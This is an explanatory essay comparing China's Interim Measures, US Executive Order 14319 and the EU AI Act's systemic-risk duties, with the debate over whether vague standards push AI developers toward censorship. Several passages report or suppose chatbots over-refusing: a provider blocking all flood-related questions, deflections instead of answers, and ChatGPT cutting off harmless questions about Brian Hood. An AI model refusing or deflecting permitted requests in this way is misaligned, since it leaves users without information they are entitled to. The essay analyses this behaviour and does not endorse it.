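# Chinese Value Mandates and Western General-Terms Requirements on AI Outputs Compared

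## What the three rules say and whom they bind

Generative AI services produce text, images, audio or video at a user's request. The best known are chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which learn patterns from huge quantities of text and then write replies. People ask these programs about history, politics and the news, and governments have begun to make rules about the answers.

The three rules are general-terms requirements, meaning that they state duties in broad words and their texts include no test of compliance. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services open to the public to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve. In July 2025, US President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence,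 requires companies that provide the most capable models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". Commentators disagree about whether the two Western rules influence developers in the same way as the Chinese one.

### China's Interim Measures

The main Chinese rule is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven ministries and agencies issued jointly and which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". The Measures do not list or define these values, which the Communist Party set out at its 2012 congress. Four are goals for the nation (prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony), four describe society (freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law) and four apply to the individual citizen (patriotism, dedication, integrity, friendship). The list gives engineers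 little help in deciding how a chatbot should answer a question about, for example, land seizures.

The same clause also bans content that Chinese laws and regulations prohibit, and it gives examples:

- incitement to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system
- content that endangers national security and interests or harms the nation's image
- incitement to separatism, and content that undermines national unity and social stability
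- advocacy of terrorism or extremism
- promotion of ethnic hatred and ethnic discrimination
- violence and obscenity
- "fake and harmful information"

The words "such as" introduce these examples, so the list is not exhaustive. It also refers to bans in other laws, which a provider therefore has to know. Some entries are fairly definite, but "harming the nation's image" could cover almost any unflattering fact.

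Article 4 covers more than socialist values. Providers must also take measures against discrimination by race, ethnicity, faith, sex, age and several other traits, and must work to make generated content more accurate and reliable. Article 7 adds a duty to raise the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of training data. The Chinese document therefore contains a call for truth as well as a ban on harming the nation's image.

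The Measures cover anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including companies that offer it to other firms' software through a programming interface. Companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are not covered. Article 4 applies to the "provision and use" of services, so users have duties too, but providers have more. Article 9 gives providers the responsibility of a producer of online content, so they are responsible for a chatbot's output roughly as if they had published it themselves. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model by further training and report to the authorities. Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also carry out a security assessment and complete a filing, in which the provider submits its safety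 assessment to the regulator before offering the service to the public.

The authorities first apply the penalties in other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those set no penalty, the authorities may warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the violation, and they may suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (PwC, 2023) notes that the final Article 21 dropped the fines and termination of service included in an earlier draft. Suspension is therefore the heaviest penalty in the Measures themselves. Criminal law still applies where a violation amounts to a crime.

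### Executive Order 14319

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, and the Federal Register published it as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). An executive order is an instruction from the US president to the executive branch, not a statute. This one works through government purchasing rather than by regulating AI companies directly. Section 3 directs agency heads to buy only LLMs developed in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles".

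The first principle, truth-seeking, applies to requests for facts or analysis. A model must answer truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The second principle, ideological neutrality, has two parts. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user's prompt calls for those judgments or they are "readily accessible" to the user. For example, a model may write a campaign speech for a user who wants one, and a developer may build in a point of view if it is open about doing so.

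These two parts differ slightly in scope. If a model leans to one side because its training text did, and nobody at the company wanted that result, the developer has not intentionally encoded anything. The order does not settle whether such a model is still a "neutral, nonpartisan tool".

Section 1 suggests what the drafters had in mind through three examples. One image model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. A third model told a user not to "misgender" anyone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. All three examples show a left-leaning slant. Nothing in section 3 rules out applying the order equally to a conservative slant, but the order gives no example of one.

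The order binds only vendors that sell LLMs to federal agencies. It calls for hesitation about regulating models "in the private marketplace", though a vendor that sells the same model to everybody may change it for everybody. The contract duty starts with contracts that agencies sign after guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending. The order gave OMB 120 days to issue that guidance, until 20 November 2025. Agencies must also revise existing contracts where practicable, and OMB may make exceptions for national security systems. The order contains no fine, but if a vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of taking the model out of service.

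### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is a regulation, the type of EU law that applies directly in every member state. The European Commission's *Article 3* sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, a standard that changes every few months. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of companies that build products on top of a model.

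Article 55 attaches four duties to models with such risk. As set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the provider must

- evaluate the model by standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, along with their sources
- document serious incidents and report them without undue delay
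- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack

Providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance or show that they comply by other adequate means.

Only the provider has these duties, according to the European Commission's FAQ on the Act. The provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. An employer who buys chatbot licences for staff is not a provider. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, which place it in the systemic-risk class, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps such as multiplications). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as systemic-risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The duties still apply if the provider releases the model as open source.

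Neither article mentions any viewpoint. The closest the Act comes to naming content is in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles and help courts interpret them. The European Commission's *Recital 110* mentions harm to democratic processes, disinformation and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" as examples of systemic risk, in a long list that also includes biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. So the EU rule has some bearing on speech, which it treats as one hazard among many.

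The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The power to impose fines began on 2 August 2026, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so it sets the cap for large developers. The European Commission's *Article 93* also lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

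| | China: Interim Measures | United States: Executive Order 14319 | European Union: AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China (users also have duties) | Vendors of LLMs to federal agencies | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What the text regulates | Outputs, with duties on training data as well | Outputs, and what the developer intended | How the provider assesses and handles risk |
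| Applies from | 15 August 2023 | Contracts signed after OMB's guidance (order signed 23 July 2025) | 2 August 2025; older models 2 August 2027; fines 2 August 2026 |
| Heaviest sanction | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws | Loss of the contract, plus decommissioning costs | Fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal or recall of the model |

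### Where the wording differs

China's Article 4 requires a set of values and prohibits a range of content. The American order requires neutrality but singles out one ideology, DEI. Whether or not that is fair to DEI, the order's wording is less neutral than the duty it imposes. The European articles don't name any ideology.

All three rules address discrimination, but in different ways. In China, providers must prevent it. Recital 110 lists harmful bias among the risks. The American order also rejects discrimination by race or sex, but treats it as part of DEI, along with concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Training a model to avoid stereotypes might satisfy Chinese and European officials but, depending on the method, lead an American contracting officer to object.

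The three rules also differ on whether state of mind matters. The American ban on encoding judgments covers only what a developer does intentionally. In Europe, the Commission can fine a provider for an intentional or negligent breach. China's Article 4 has no such condition, so the ban as written applies even if the company tried hard to stop its chatbot from producing the forbidden sentence. This is a large difference on paper, because developers cannot fully predict what their systems will produce.

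### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, because the legislator decides in advance what counts as too fast and drivers can check their speed against the limit. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, and someone decides afterwards whether the driver went too fast for the road and the weather. Rules are predictable but crude, since a limit of 50 still allows driving at 49 in thick fog. Standards fit individual cases better, but they leave drivers unsure what is allowed and give considerable power to whoever decides.

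The AI Act contains both open-ended standards and numerical thresholds. It defines a "general-purpose" model by a standard, "significant generality", and the European Commission accepts that this definition gives providers no specific criteria. The Commission's guidelines therefore add a threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. This threshold is only indicative, because a model above it may lack generality and a model below it may have enough. The 10^25 threshold for presuming systemic risk is firmer. A provider can estimate before a large training run whether the presumption will apply, but it cannot work out from Article 55 how much mitigation is enough. Gil Gasiola (2025), in *The GPAI Code of Practice*, a commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, described the duties on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models as "subject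 to considerable vagueness".

The United States is much the same. A company there knows whether it has a federal contract but has to guess what "nonpartisan" will mean. In China, a company also has to guess whether its service needs a filing, because deciding whether it has the "capacity for social mobilization" takes judgement.

Broad drafting can be reasonable, although it leaves somebody else to work out the details. Users can type anything into a chatbot, and no legislator could list the right answers in advance. The American order directs OMB to "avoid over-prescription" and leave vendors room for different approaches.

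### From broad words to a single answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a rally speech accusing the government of hiding how many people died in last month's flood, and reports of the death toll conflict.

In China the speech might count as "fake and harmful information" or as a threat to social stability. Even a true accusation might harm the nation's image, and the provision on that harm has no exception for true statements. Under the American order, the exception for prompted judgments seems to apply because the user asked for the political judgment, so the developer faces little risk unless the model writes such speeches only against one party. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider to consider whether a model that can produce thousands of such speeches, true or false, poses a risk to society, but it does not determine whether any single speech is allowed.

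These broad duties can't be checked until they are operationalized, which means turning them into a test, a threshold, a document or a procedure. Article 8 of the Chinese Measures requires a small part of this by making providers who use human labelers write "clear, specific, and feasible tagging rules". For the flood speech, such a rule might be to mark as a violation any reply that alleges a cover-up without an official source. An American agency might run the request twice, once about a Republican administration and once about a Democratic one, and compare the results. A European provider might have testers try to extract a hundred versions for a hundred towns and record how far they got. These examples are invented, but they show that a check can be much narrower than the duty behind it and could miss the duty's purpose.

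Overcompliance means restricting or changing more output than the rule, correctly read, requires. Suppose the correct reading forbids only invented death tolls, but a nervous provider blocks every request that mentions both the flood and the government. People who want the official toll or the form for claiming compensation then get nothing. A provider can also overcomply by altering answers, for example by adding the official account of the flood to every reply. The definition depends on a correct reading, which a broad standard does not supply in advance, so anyone who accuses a developer of overcompliance is also making a claim about what the rule means.

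A refusal is an explicit statement by the model that it will not answer or carry out a request, such as "I can't help with that speech." A deflection avoids the request without openly refusing. For example, the chatbot might offer tips on preparing for floods or suggest consulting the emergency ministry's website. A refusal at least shows users that there is a limit, but they can mistake a deflection for a poor answer. Researchers who count phrases like "I can't" will also miss deflections. Neither kind of reply proves that a law caused it, since a company in a country with no rule on the subject may still not want its product to write rally speeches.

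Chinese chatbots are known for avoiding subjects such as the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The breadth of Article 4 is an obvious possible cause, but "nonpartisan" and "systemic risk" are broad terms too. Does broad wording alone create the pressures seen in China, or is something else needed?

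## The case that vague rules work alike everywhere

Several critics of the American order think broad wording is enough to influence companies, as long as the government behind it has something they want or fear. Within days of the order's signing, Jim Secreto, a Commerce Department official under President Biden, said it resembled China's approach because both governments use state power to suppress views they dislike. The Associated Press (AP) quoted him in July 2025, in a story that The Star ran as *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants*.

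Secreto's comparison doesn't depend on the two governments using the same methods. AP reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, audits models, approves them before release and requires them to filter out subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings. The American order requires no filter, and a company can show that its chatbot is neutral by disclosing some of the policies that guide it. Secreto called the American route "softer but still coercive", with federal contracts as the leverage. He expected companies to censor themselves to keep the government's favour and its money.

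Secreto also expected companies to find compliance extremely difficult, because a language model reflects the contradictions and biases in its training text. This strengthens his argument, since a company that can't be sure its model complies has a reason to please whoever will judge it.

But Secreto was making a prediction, and in July 2025 there was little evidence to check it against. Microsoft, a large federal supplier, declined to comment on the order. Its silence is consistent with Secreto's account, but the company may also have had nothing to say until the procurement rules were finished. OpenAI said it was waiting for detailed guidance but believed ChatGPT already met the requirements. In the same story, Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, rejected the comparison with China.

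### Contracts as leverage

The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) explains the argument about contracts in more detail. The center, a law and policy institute at New York University, considers the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" so vague that agency heads could use it as they please, for example to press a company to keep its chatbot from repeating reports of intelligence leaks or conflicts of interest. Large sums are at stake, since in July 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each entered a prototype agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and such agreements can lead to bigger contracts.

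In the center's scenario, a chatbot's answer offends the administration and goes viral, and officials threaten the company's contracts. The company could sue, because punishing a viewpoint may violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. But lawsuits take years, so the company may prefer to give in.

The center offers two precedents. President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's federal contracts after he fell out with its owner, Elon Musk, but later backed off. In 2019 Amazon sued over a $10 billion military cloud contract that had gone to Microsoft. It alleged retaliation against its founder, Jeff Bezos, whose newspaper, the *Washington Post*, had criticised the president. The suit ended after the Pentagon drew up a new contract and gave Amazon a share. Neither dispute depended on a vague standard. A president can threaten contracts over a personal quarrel without an executive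 order on neutrality, so these cases are better evidence that contracts give the government power than that broad wording does.

A frightened company could block certain subjects, but keyword filters are crude. A filter for "climate change" would also have to cover "global warming" and "greenhouse gases", and users wouldn't know which words to avoid. The Brennan Center worries more about methods that users can't see. A company could instruct its model to recognise only two sexes or treat executive orders as authoritative sources, or it could train the model on articles that deny climate science, and the answers would still sound neutral. The center concedes that companies might change their publicity and leave their models alone, since the order gives vendors some latitude.

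### A ranking of six jurisdictions

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that advocates freedom of expression, extends the argument beyond the United States. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) led its report *That Violates My Policies*, which scores the law and public policy on AI-generated content in six jurisdictions. They chose the six using a Stanford ranking of countries' AI activity, and also considered geography, population, political freedom and existing or forthcoming AI legislation. Outside experts wrote the chapters on Brazil, China, India and South Korea, and the three project leaders wrote those on the United States and the EU.

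The chapters all cover general protection of speech, AI laws, defamation, explicit content, hate speech, elections, copyright and measures that support expression, such as AI literacy programmes. The benchmark is international human rights law, under which a state may restrict speech only through a law, for a legitimate aim, and no further than necessary. The authors object to vague restrictions whatever their aim, because vagueness gives officials and companies discretion over lawful speech.

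| Jurisdiction | Score (higher protects speech more) | The authors' main concern |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 93.8% | Differing state laws, for example on political deepfakes |
| European Union | 91.3% | Broad hate-speech rules and poorly defined "systemic risk" |
| Brazil | 85.8% | A pending AI bill with vague definitions |
| South Korea | 70.0% | Strict defamation law |
| India | 58.5% | Over-removal of lawful speech and selective enforcement |
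| China | 12.0% | Required ideological conformity, advance censorship and political oversight |

These scores seem to count against the view that the three rules are alike, since the EU is only 2.5 points behind the United States but 79.3 points ahead of China. But they grade a whole body of law. The American score includes the First Amendment, so first place is weak evidence about the executive order alone. The authors argue that vague law and vague company policy both narrow lawful speech, so speech can become more restricted even in a country with a high score, though they don't claim that Brussels or Washington censors as Beijing does.

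Company policy matters because companies turn the law into rules a chatbot can follow. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues reviewed the usage policies of eight AI companies and found that most stated their limits on hate speech and disinformation in vague terms, without explaining the purpose of those limits. Sometimes the law calls for a usage policy. Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI exempted chatbots on condition that their usage policy prohibited "discriminatory or harmful" content, but didn't define "harmful". A company that wanted the exemption had to write the ban and guess how far it reached, and it was safest to interpret it broadly.

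The same study's chatbot tests complicate this account, because refusals had fallen since 2024 while company policies remained vague. Vague wording may make companies more cautious, but other pressures, such as competition for users, can evidently outweigh that effect.

### Europe and the United States as the same danger

The case against the EU rests on a 2018 warning from the United Nations' expert on freedom of expression that vague duties backed by severe penalties press companies to remove too much. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues apply this warning to the AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk and to a similar duty that the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, places on the largest platforms and search engines.

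Their most concrete example of a company overreacting comes from defamation law. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT produced false statements about him. ChatGPT later ended conversations abruptly when his name came up, and outside experts think OpenAI had hard-coded the block. If they are right, one legal threat stopped ChatGPT from answering even harmless questions about him. But Hood was complaining about specific false statements under a long-established branch of law, so the episode is little evidence of how companies react to a vague term like "systemic risk".

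In *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on "Woke AI"*, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2025) treat American "neutrality" and European "systemic risk" as one problem. In October 2025 the Dutch data protection authority warned that chatbots from OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and others gave biased voting advice. It suggested this might violate the AI Act and passed its findings to the European Commission. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt see this as the same complaint President Trump makes, that chatbots are not producing the political content officials think they should. They ask why a chatbot should have to be more neutral than a partisan newspaper, and how anyone could measure neutrality impartially.

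They also object to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which lists "radicalising" and "hateful" content as possible risks. They think those words could cover ordinary arguments about immigration, Gaza or gender identity, and they call such open wording "a recipe for politicized enforcement". As early signs, they cite the DSA, under which officials threatened to close platforms after riots in France and warned Musk over his 2024 interview with Trump. But the DSA is a different law, and when they wrote, the Commission could not yet fine anyone under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Their stronger point is that a future, less liberal government would inherit the same wording.

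Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt argued in October 2025 that the US administration was pressing companies to adopt "its own definition of acceptable viewpoints" and that the country's lead was fragile. Their example was Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which was then valued at $183 billion. No contract clause was involved, but Amodei had just defended the company in public after David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused it of building "woke AI".

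### Neutrality as an ideology

Other writers say the order's idea of neutrality is itself partisan. In *Information Access of the Oppressed*, Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja (2026) place the order beside a Chinese technical document on core socialist values and call both "ideological imposition" on what models produce. Their third example is Musk's chatbot Grok, which promoted conspiracy theories about South Africa that Musk's own interest had helped make mainstream. This example broadens their subject to the capture of information systems by anyone powerful, including a private owner. The paper is about the design of information platforms, and the comparison with China is a motive for that work rather than a finding.

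Genevieve Smith argues in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* (2026) that federal policy assumes well-designed AI yields neutral truth, and so treats any attempt to correct bias as political interference. She describes a hospital algorithm that gave Black patients half the care of equally sick white patients because it predicted healthcare costs rather than illness. Under the administration's view of neutrality, she says, requiring companies to look for such errors would be an "ideological agenda". The case shows why leaving a system alone isn't automatically neutral, but it is weaker evidence about the executive order, which covers language models and not predictive algorithms like this one.

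J.B. Branch, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, wrote in DC Journal that the order presents authoritarian control "in the language of neutrality". In his view, the order is at best an empty threat that still leads startups to censor themselves and researchers to hold back findings that someone might call "woke". At worst, companies submit models for ideological vetting, which would mirror China's approach.

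This criticism is in tension with the complaint about vagueness. If the order is really a demand to drop DEI, companies know what officials want and the standard is clear. Both complaints can hold only if the order's text is vague but officials' preferences are known. "Nonpartisan" is vague, but Sacks publicly thanked Chris Rufo, a conservative activist against DEI programmes, for helping to define "woke". A developer may not know where the legal line is and still know which side of it is safer. The same could be true in China, where the twelve values are abstract but every developer knows that Tiananmen is a dangerous topic.

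### The shared argument

These writers disagree about plenty, including whether bias correction is good. Most of them nevertheless rely on some version of the following argument:

1. The standard is unclear, so a developer can't tell from the text whether an output complies.
2. The state decides what the standard means, often after the developer has built the model.
3. A breach costs the developer more than caution does.
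4. One model serves all customers, so caution adopted to satisfy one government spreads to everybody.

It follows that developers will overcomply, even for users the rule was never meant to affect. None of the premises involves the Communist Party, censorship or the form of government, so the argument seems to apply everywhere. It predicts the direction of the pressure but not its size, so it is compatible with a score of 12.0% for China and 93.8% for the United States.

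Whether the standard stays unclear depends on what officials wrote after the rules came out. Chinese test requirements, American contract terms and the European Code of Practice could each specify what a developer should check, which would make the vagueness of the original text matter less. Research on measuring political neutrality is also relevant, because no contract clause can make "nonpartisan" precise if nobody can measure it.

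The premise about state power depends on what happens when a developer disagrees. If a court can overrule an agency before the company runs out of patience or money, the state loses some of its control over what a rule means. Lawfare's *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order* considers the order probably constitutional but warns that the administration could still use procurement as a "cudgel" against companies it considers too left-wing. The relevant evidence is the record of appeals, lawsuits and negotiations in each jurisdiction.

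Caution can also hurt a vendor, because users may leave a chatbot that won't answer. An American vendor can even get into trouble by refusing, since one of the order's own examples of bias is an image model's refusal. Formal models of incentives under unclear law show when caution is the cheaper choice, and actual penalties show how much a breach costs.

Whether caution spreads depends partly on engineering. If a developer can't afford to maintain separate models for the government and the public, a purchasing rule changes the public product as well. Lawfare sets out this argument but finds it weakened by fine-tuning, further training that can adapt one base model for different customers at lower cost. Caution could also spread across borders. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warned in *An Export We Don’t Want* in July 2026 that AI tools could carry the speech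 norms of repressive governments to countries whose laws protect expression. Comparing what Chinese and Western models refuse, across languages and versions, can show how far this has happened.

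## The case that the Chinese rule differs in kind

People who reject the comparison with China mostly accept that all three rules are vague, but they disagree with Secreto and the other critics about how much one can conclude from this. Some legal scholars think the important thing is how much power a state has over a company that guesses wrong about what a rule requires. The Trump administration argues that a government may choose what it buys, and the European Commission presents its law as a way to manage hazards. Anyone can accept one of these arguments and reject the others.

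### Power over the whole market

Ge Chen, who teaches media and information law at Durham University, wrote the China chapter in the report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues. He argues that the Interim Measures oblige companies to use AI in the service of the state's ideology, which goes well beyond applying ordinary content rules to a new technology. The duty covers every stage, from choosing training data to designing the algorithm and running the service. In practice, Chen says, developers must leave politically sensitive material out of the training data, which he calls preemptive censorship. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025), in *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, draw on his chapter and call the result "censorship by design".

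A takedown order removes something already written, whereas filtering the training data happens before anyone asks a question, and users can't see what is missing. The Brennan Center fears that American vendors could quietly do something similar, but neither Western rule requires it.

The Chinese state also controls who may enter the market. Citing Wired, Northeastern Global News (2026) reports that every AI company in China must register with the regulator and show that its products avoid risks, including "violating core socialist values". The Measures exempt companies that don't serve the public, but a developer that wants a mass audience can hardly avoid registering. Chen adds that China in effect bans most foreign models, including ChatGPT. Chinese users therefore have few alternatives if they dislike a chatbot's answers, and developers have no public market at home that is free of the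 rule.

An American vendor can turn down federal work and still sell its chatbot to everyone else. For vendors that want the work, the order tells OMB to "account for technical limitations" in its guidance. ChinaTalk's *AI in Chains* reads Article 4 of the Chinese Measures as requiring providers to censor prohibited content whether or not that is technically feasible. An unforeseen mistake might therefore violate the Chinese rule but be excusable under the American one.

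Chen's examples from older Chinese law suggest that clearer wording would not help much. Online defamation becomes "serious", and so potentially criminal, once a post has more than 5,000 views or 500 shares. These thresholds are precise, but they do not protect critics if the state can decide that criticism is defamation. The same judicial interpretation also covers defamation that seriously endangers "social order and national interests", and Chen reports numerous prosecutions of people who had criticised Mao Zedong, Xi Jinping or other leaders.

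Enforcement is also selective. According to Chen, the authorities act quickly against rumours that embarrass the government but often tolerate rumours that support nationalist feeling. Rules from 2019 on online content also encourage people to publish material that promotes Xi Jinping Thought and the core socialist values, and require platforms to display state-endorsed material prominently on home pages, in search results and among trending topics. Neither the American order nor the AI Act requires companies to promote an official doctrine.

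In *State, Society, and Market*, Xuechen Chen (Northeastern University London) and Xu challenge the common view of Chinese AI governance as monolithic and driven by the state, and examine a more complex set of actors, tools and norms. Their work is a useful warning against treating every Chinese rule as an order from the top, but a company that helped influence a rule still has to comply with it.

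The argument from power distinguishes China from the United States more clearly than from Europe. A provider can escape the AI Act only by staying out of the EU market, and the Commission can seek a model's withdrawal. The EU does differ from China in not requiring approval before launch, but a defender of the European rules still needs to address what the law requires as well as the power to enforce it.

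Critics reply that the federal government is so large a customer that its demands can change the product everyone else uses. Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) made this point soon after the signing. Such an effect on the private market is hard to call accidental, because the order's backers were hoping for it. Chris Rufo, the activist who helped to define "woke AI" for the administration, welcomed it in City Journal, writing that Washington is often the biggest customer of large technology firms, so its contract terms will "profoundly influence the future of artificial intelligence". Trump himself encouraged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

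Neil Sahota, a technologist who advises the United Nations on AI, suggested that companies could make separate "anti-woke" chatbots for the government, with fewer safeguards. NPR quoted him in *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025), which Michigan Public ran. If Sahota is right, the public product might hardly change.

The president can still put pressure on a company that declines federal contracts. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama point to Meta, which relaxed its moderation rules and ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025. When a reporter asked Trump whether the company had done this because of his threats against its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, he answered "Probably." Trump had an incentive to claim credit, so his answer proves little about Meta's motives, but it does show that he was comfortable with the idea that threats had changed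 a company's speech rules. The argument from power still holds in a weaker form. Unlike a Chinese developer that fails its assessment, an American developer under pressure can keep selling its model to the public while it argues.

### The government as a buyer

The administration's argument starts from the fact that customers specify what they want. The White House's *Executive Order 14319* (2025) advises caution in regulating private models but cites an "obligation not to procure" models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. An agency that uses a chatbot to answer questions about benefits has good reason to want accurate answers. The order also builds on a 2020 order about trustworthy AI in government, so the administration can present it as a continuation of existing purchasing policy.

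Lawfare, which is no friend of the order's rhetoric, accepts much of this. It treats the Unbiased AI Principles as product specifications, because they cover the models that agencies buy and leave the rest of a vendor's business alone. (That distinction also matters to the order's constitutionality.)

The administration also claims that the order removes ideology and puts nothing in its place. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the order as protection against outputs that ideologies such as DEI have biased "at the cost of accuracy". Trump said the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality". On this view, the two countries' rules do opposite things, since China gives developers a list of values to uphold and the United States tells vendors to stop adding their own.

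The administration's best example was Google's Gemini, the image model that altered Vikings and the Founding Fathers. Google apologised and said it had overcorrected for diversity, including in cases that "should clearly not show a range". Buyers of any political view could consider that a defect.

The disclosure provision is better evidence of a difference from China. The order requires vendors to be open about ideological judgments, and a vendor can comply by disclosing its evaluations, its specifications or its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Lawfare calls this a low bar and notes that Anthropic and xAI already publish system prompts. Disclosure does not satisfy Article 4 of the Chinese Measures. A chatbot that argued for multiparty elections would still be unlawful if its provider published the instruction to do so.

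But neutrality is itself a contested value. Rufo, who helped to define the problem for the White House, writes that "the choice of values is inevitable" for every AI company, and that the only question is which values it chooses. He wants models to be factual and neutral, but also "aligned with America's national interests". The order contains no such requirement, and Rufo's hopes don't bind any contracting officer, but he evidently expected the order to favour some values over others.

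Rufo and Lawfare also disagree about what the order prohibits, though both support its principles. Rufo treats the description of DEI in section 1 as a list of things the government won't buy, including models that incorporate concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Lawfare regards section 1 as a purportedly nonbinding political preamble and points out that the order's definitions don't mention DEI. A vendor whose chatbot explains systemic racism as many sociologists do could lose the contract on Rufo's reading, but probably has nothing to fear on Lawfare's.

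The same efforts to reduce bias can also look neutral to one administration and partisan to the next. As Brookings recounts, President Biden warned in his order on AI that irresponsible use had worsened existing inequities, and he called for protection against unlawful discrimination. Trump called that focus on equity a "toxic" ideology. A company that had worked to reduce bias under Biden might have to present the same work to Trump's officials as evidence of accuracy.

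The administration's AI Action Plan, released on the same day as the order, weakens its claim to have removed ideology. The plan directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to delete references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. It also told the institute's AI centre to check Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party propaganda. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues think the instruction about Chinese models raises questions about the limits of viewpoint neutrality, even though the administration framed it as opposition to foreign censorship. The deletions seem to be stronger evidence against that claim, because climate change is a subject of physical science and removing it from the guidance does not obviously promote truth.

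Critics also see a double standard in enforcement. Few right-wing commentators responded when Musk's Grok posted antisemitic tirades in July 2025, NPR reported, and his company xAI received a Pentagon contract days later. The contract came before the order, so it is not evidence of how agencies apply the Unbiased AI Principles, but it helps explain why critics doubt that officials will treat every slant alike.

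Lawfare disputes the claim that neutrality is impossible. It agrees that "strong" neutrality, a view from nowhere, is impossible, because every choice of training data and feedback puts values into a model. But it defends "weak" neutrality, which requires only that a model avoid taking firm, unsolicited positions on contested social and political issues, at least without making clear that it is doing so. It argues that people can tell an open-minded conversation partner from a dogmatic activist, and that it is reasonable for a government to prefer the former.

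This is a sensible aim, but somebody still has to decide which issues are contested. Sahota asked whether a statement about the importance of measles vaccination now counts as politically charged. A model that presents vaccination as an open question would be neutral between political camps but misleading about medicine, and the order calls for both truth and neutrality. It is also unclear whether anyone can measure weak neutrality. The administration's argument therefore works better as a claim about degree. Asking a vendor for fewer opinions is a smaller demand than asking it for the state's opinions, but someone still has to judge which opinions to remove.

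### Hazards and opinions in Europe

European defenders can point out more simply that none of the duties the European Commission lists for models with systemic risk, from notifying the Commission to guarding against cyberattack, mentions opinions. A company could fulfil them all even if its chatbot ridiculed the Commission.

The Commission also left the first draft of the details to 13 independent experts, who developed the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including AI companies and civil society groups (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), a policy brief for the think tank interface, explains that a provider sets risk thresholds in advance, tests its model against them during development, and then decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or stop. The Code calls for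 state-of-the-art mitigation but doesn't specify which measures to use.

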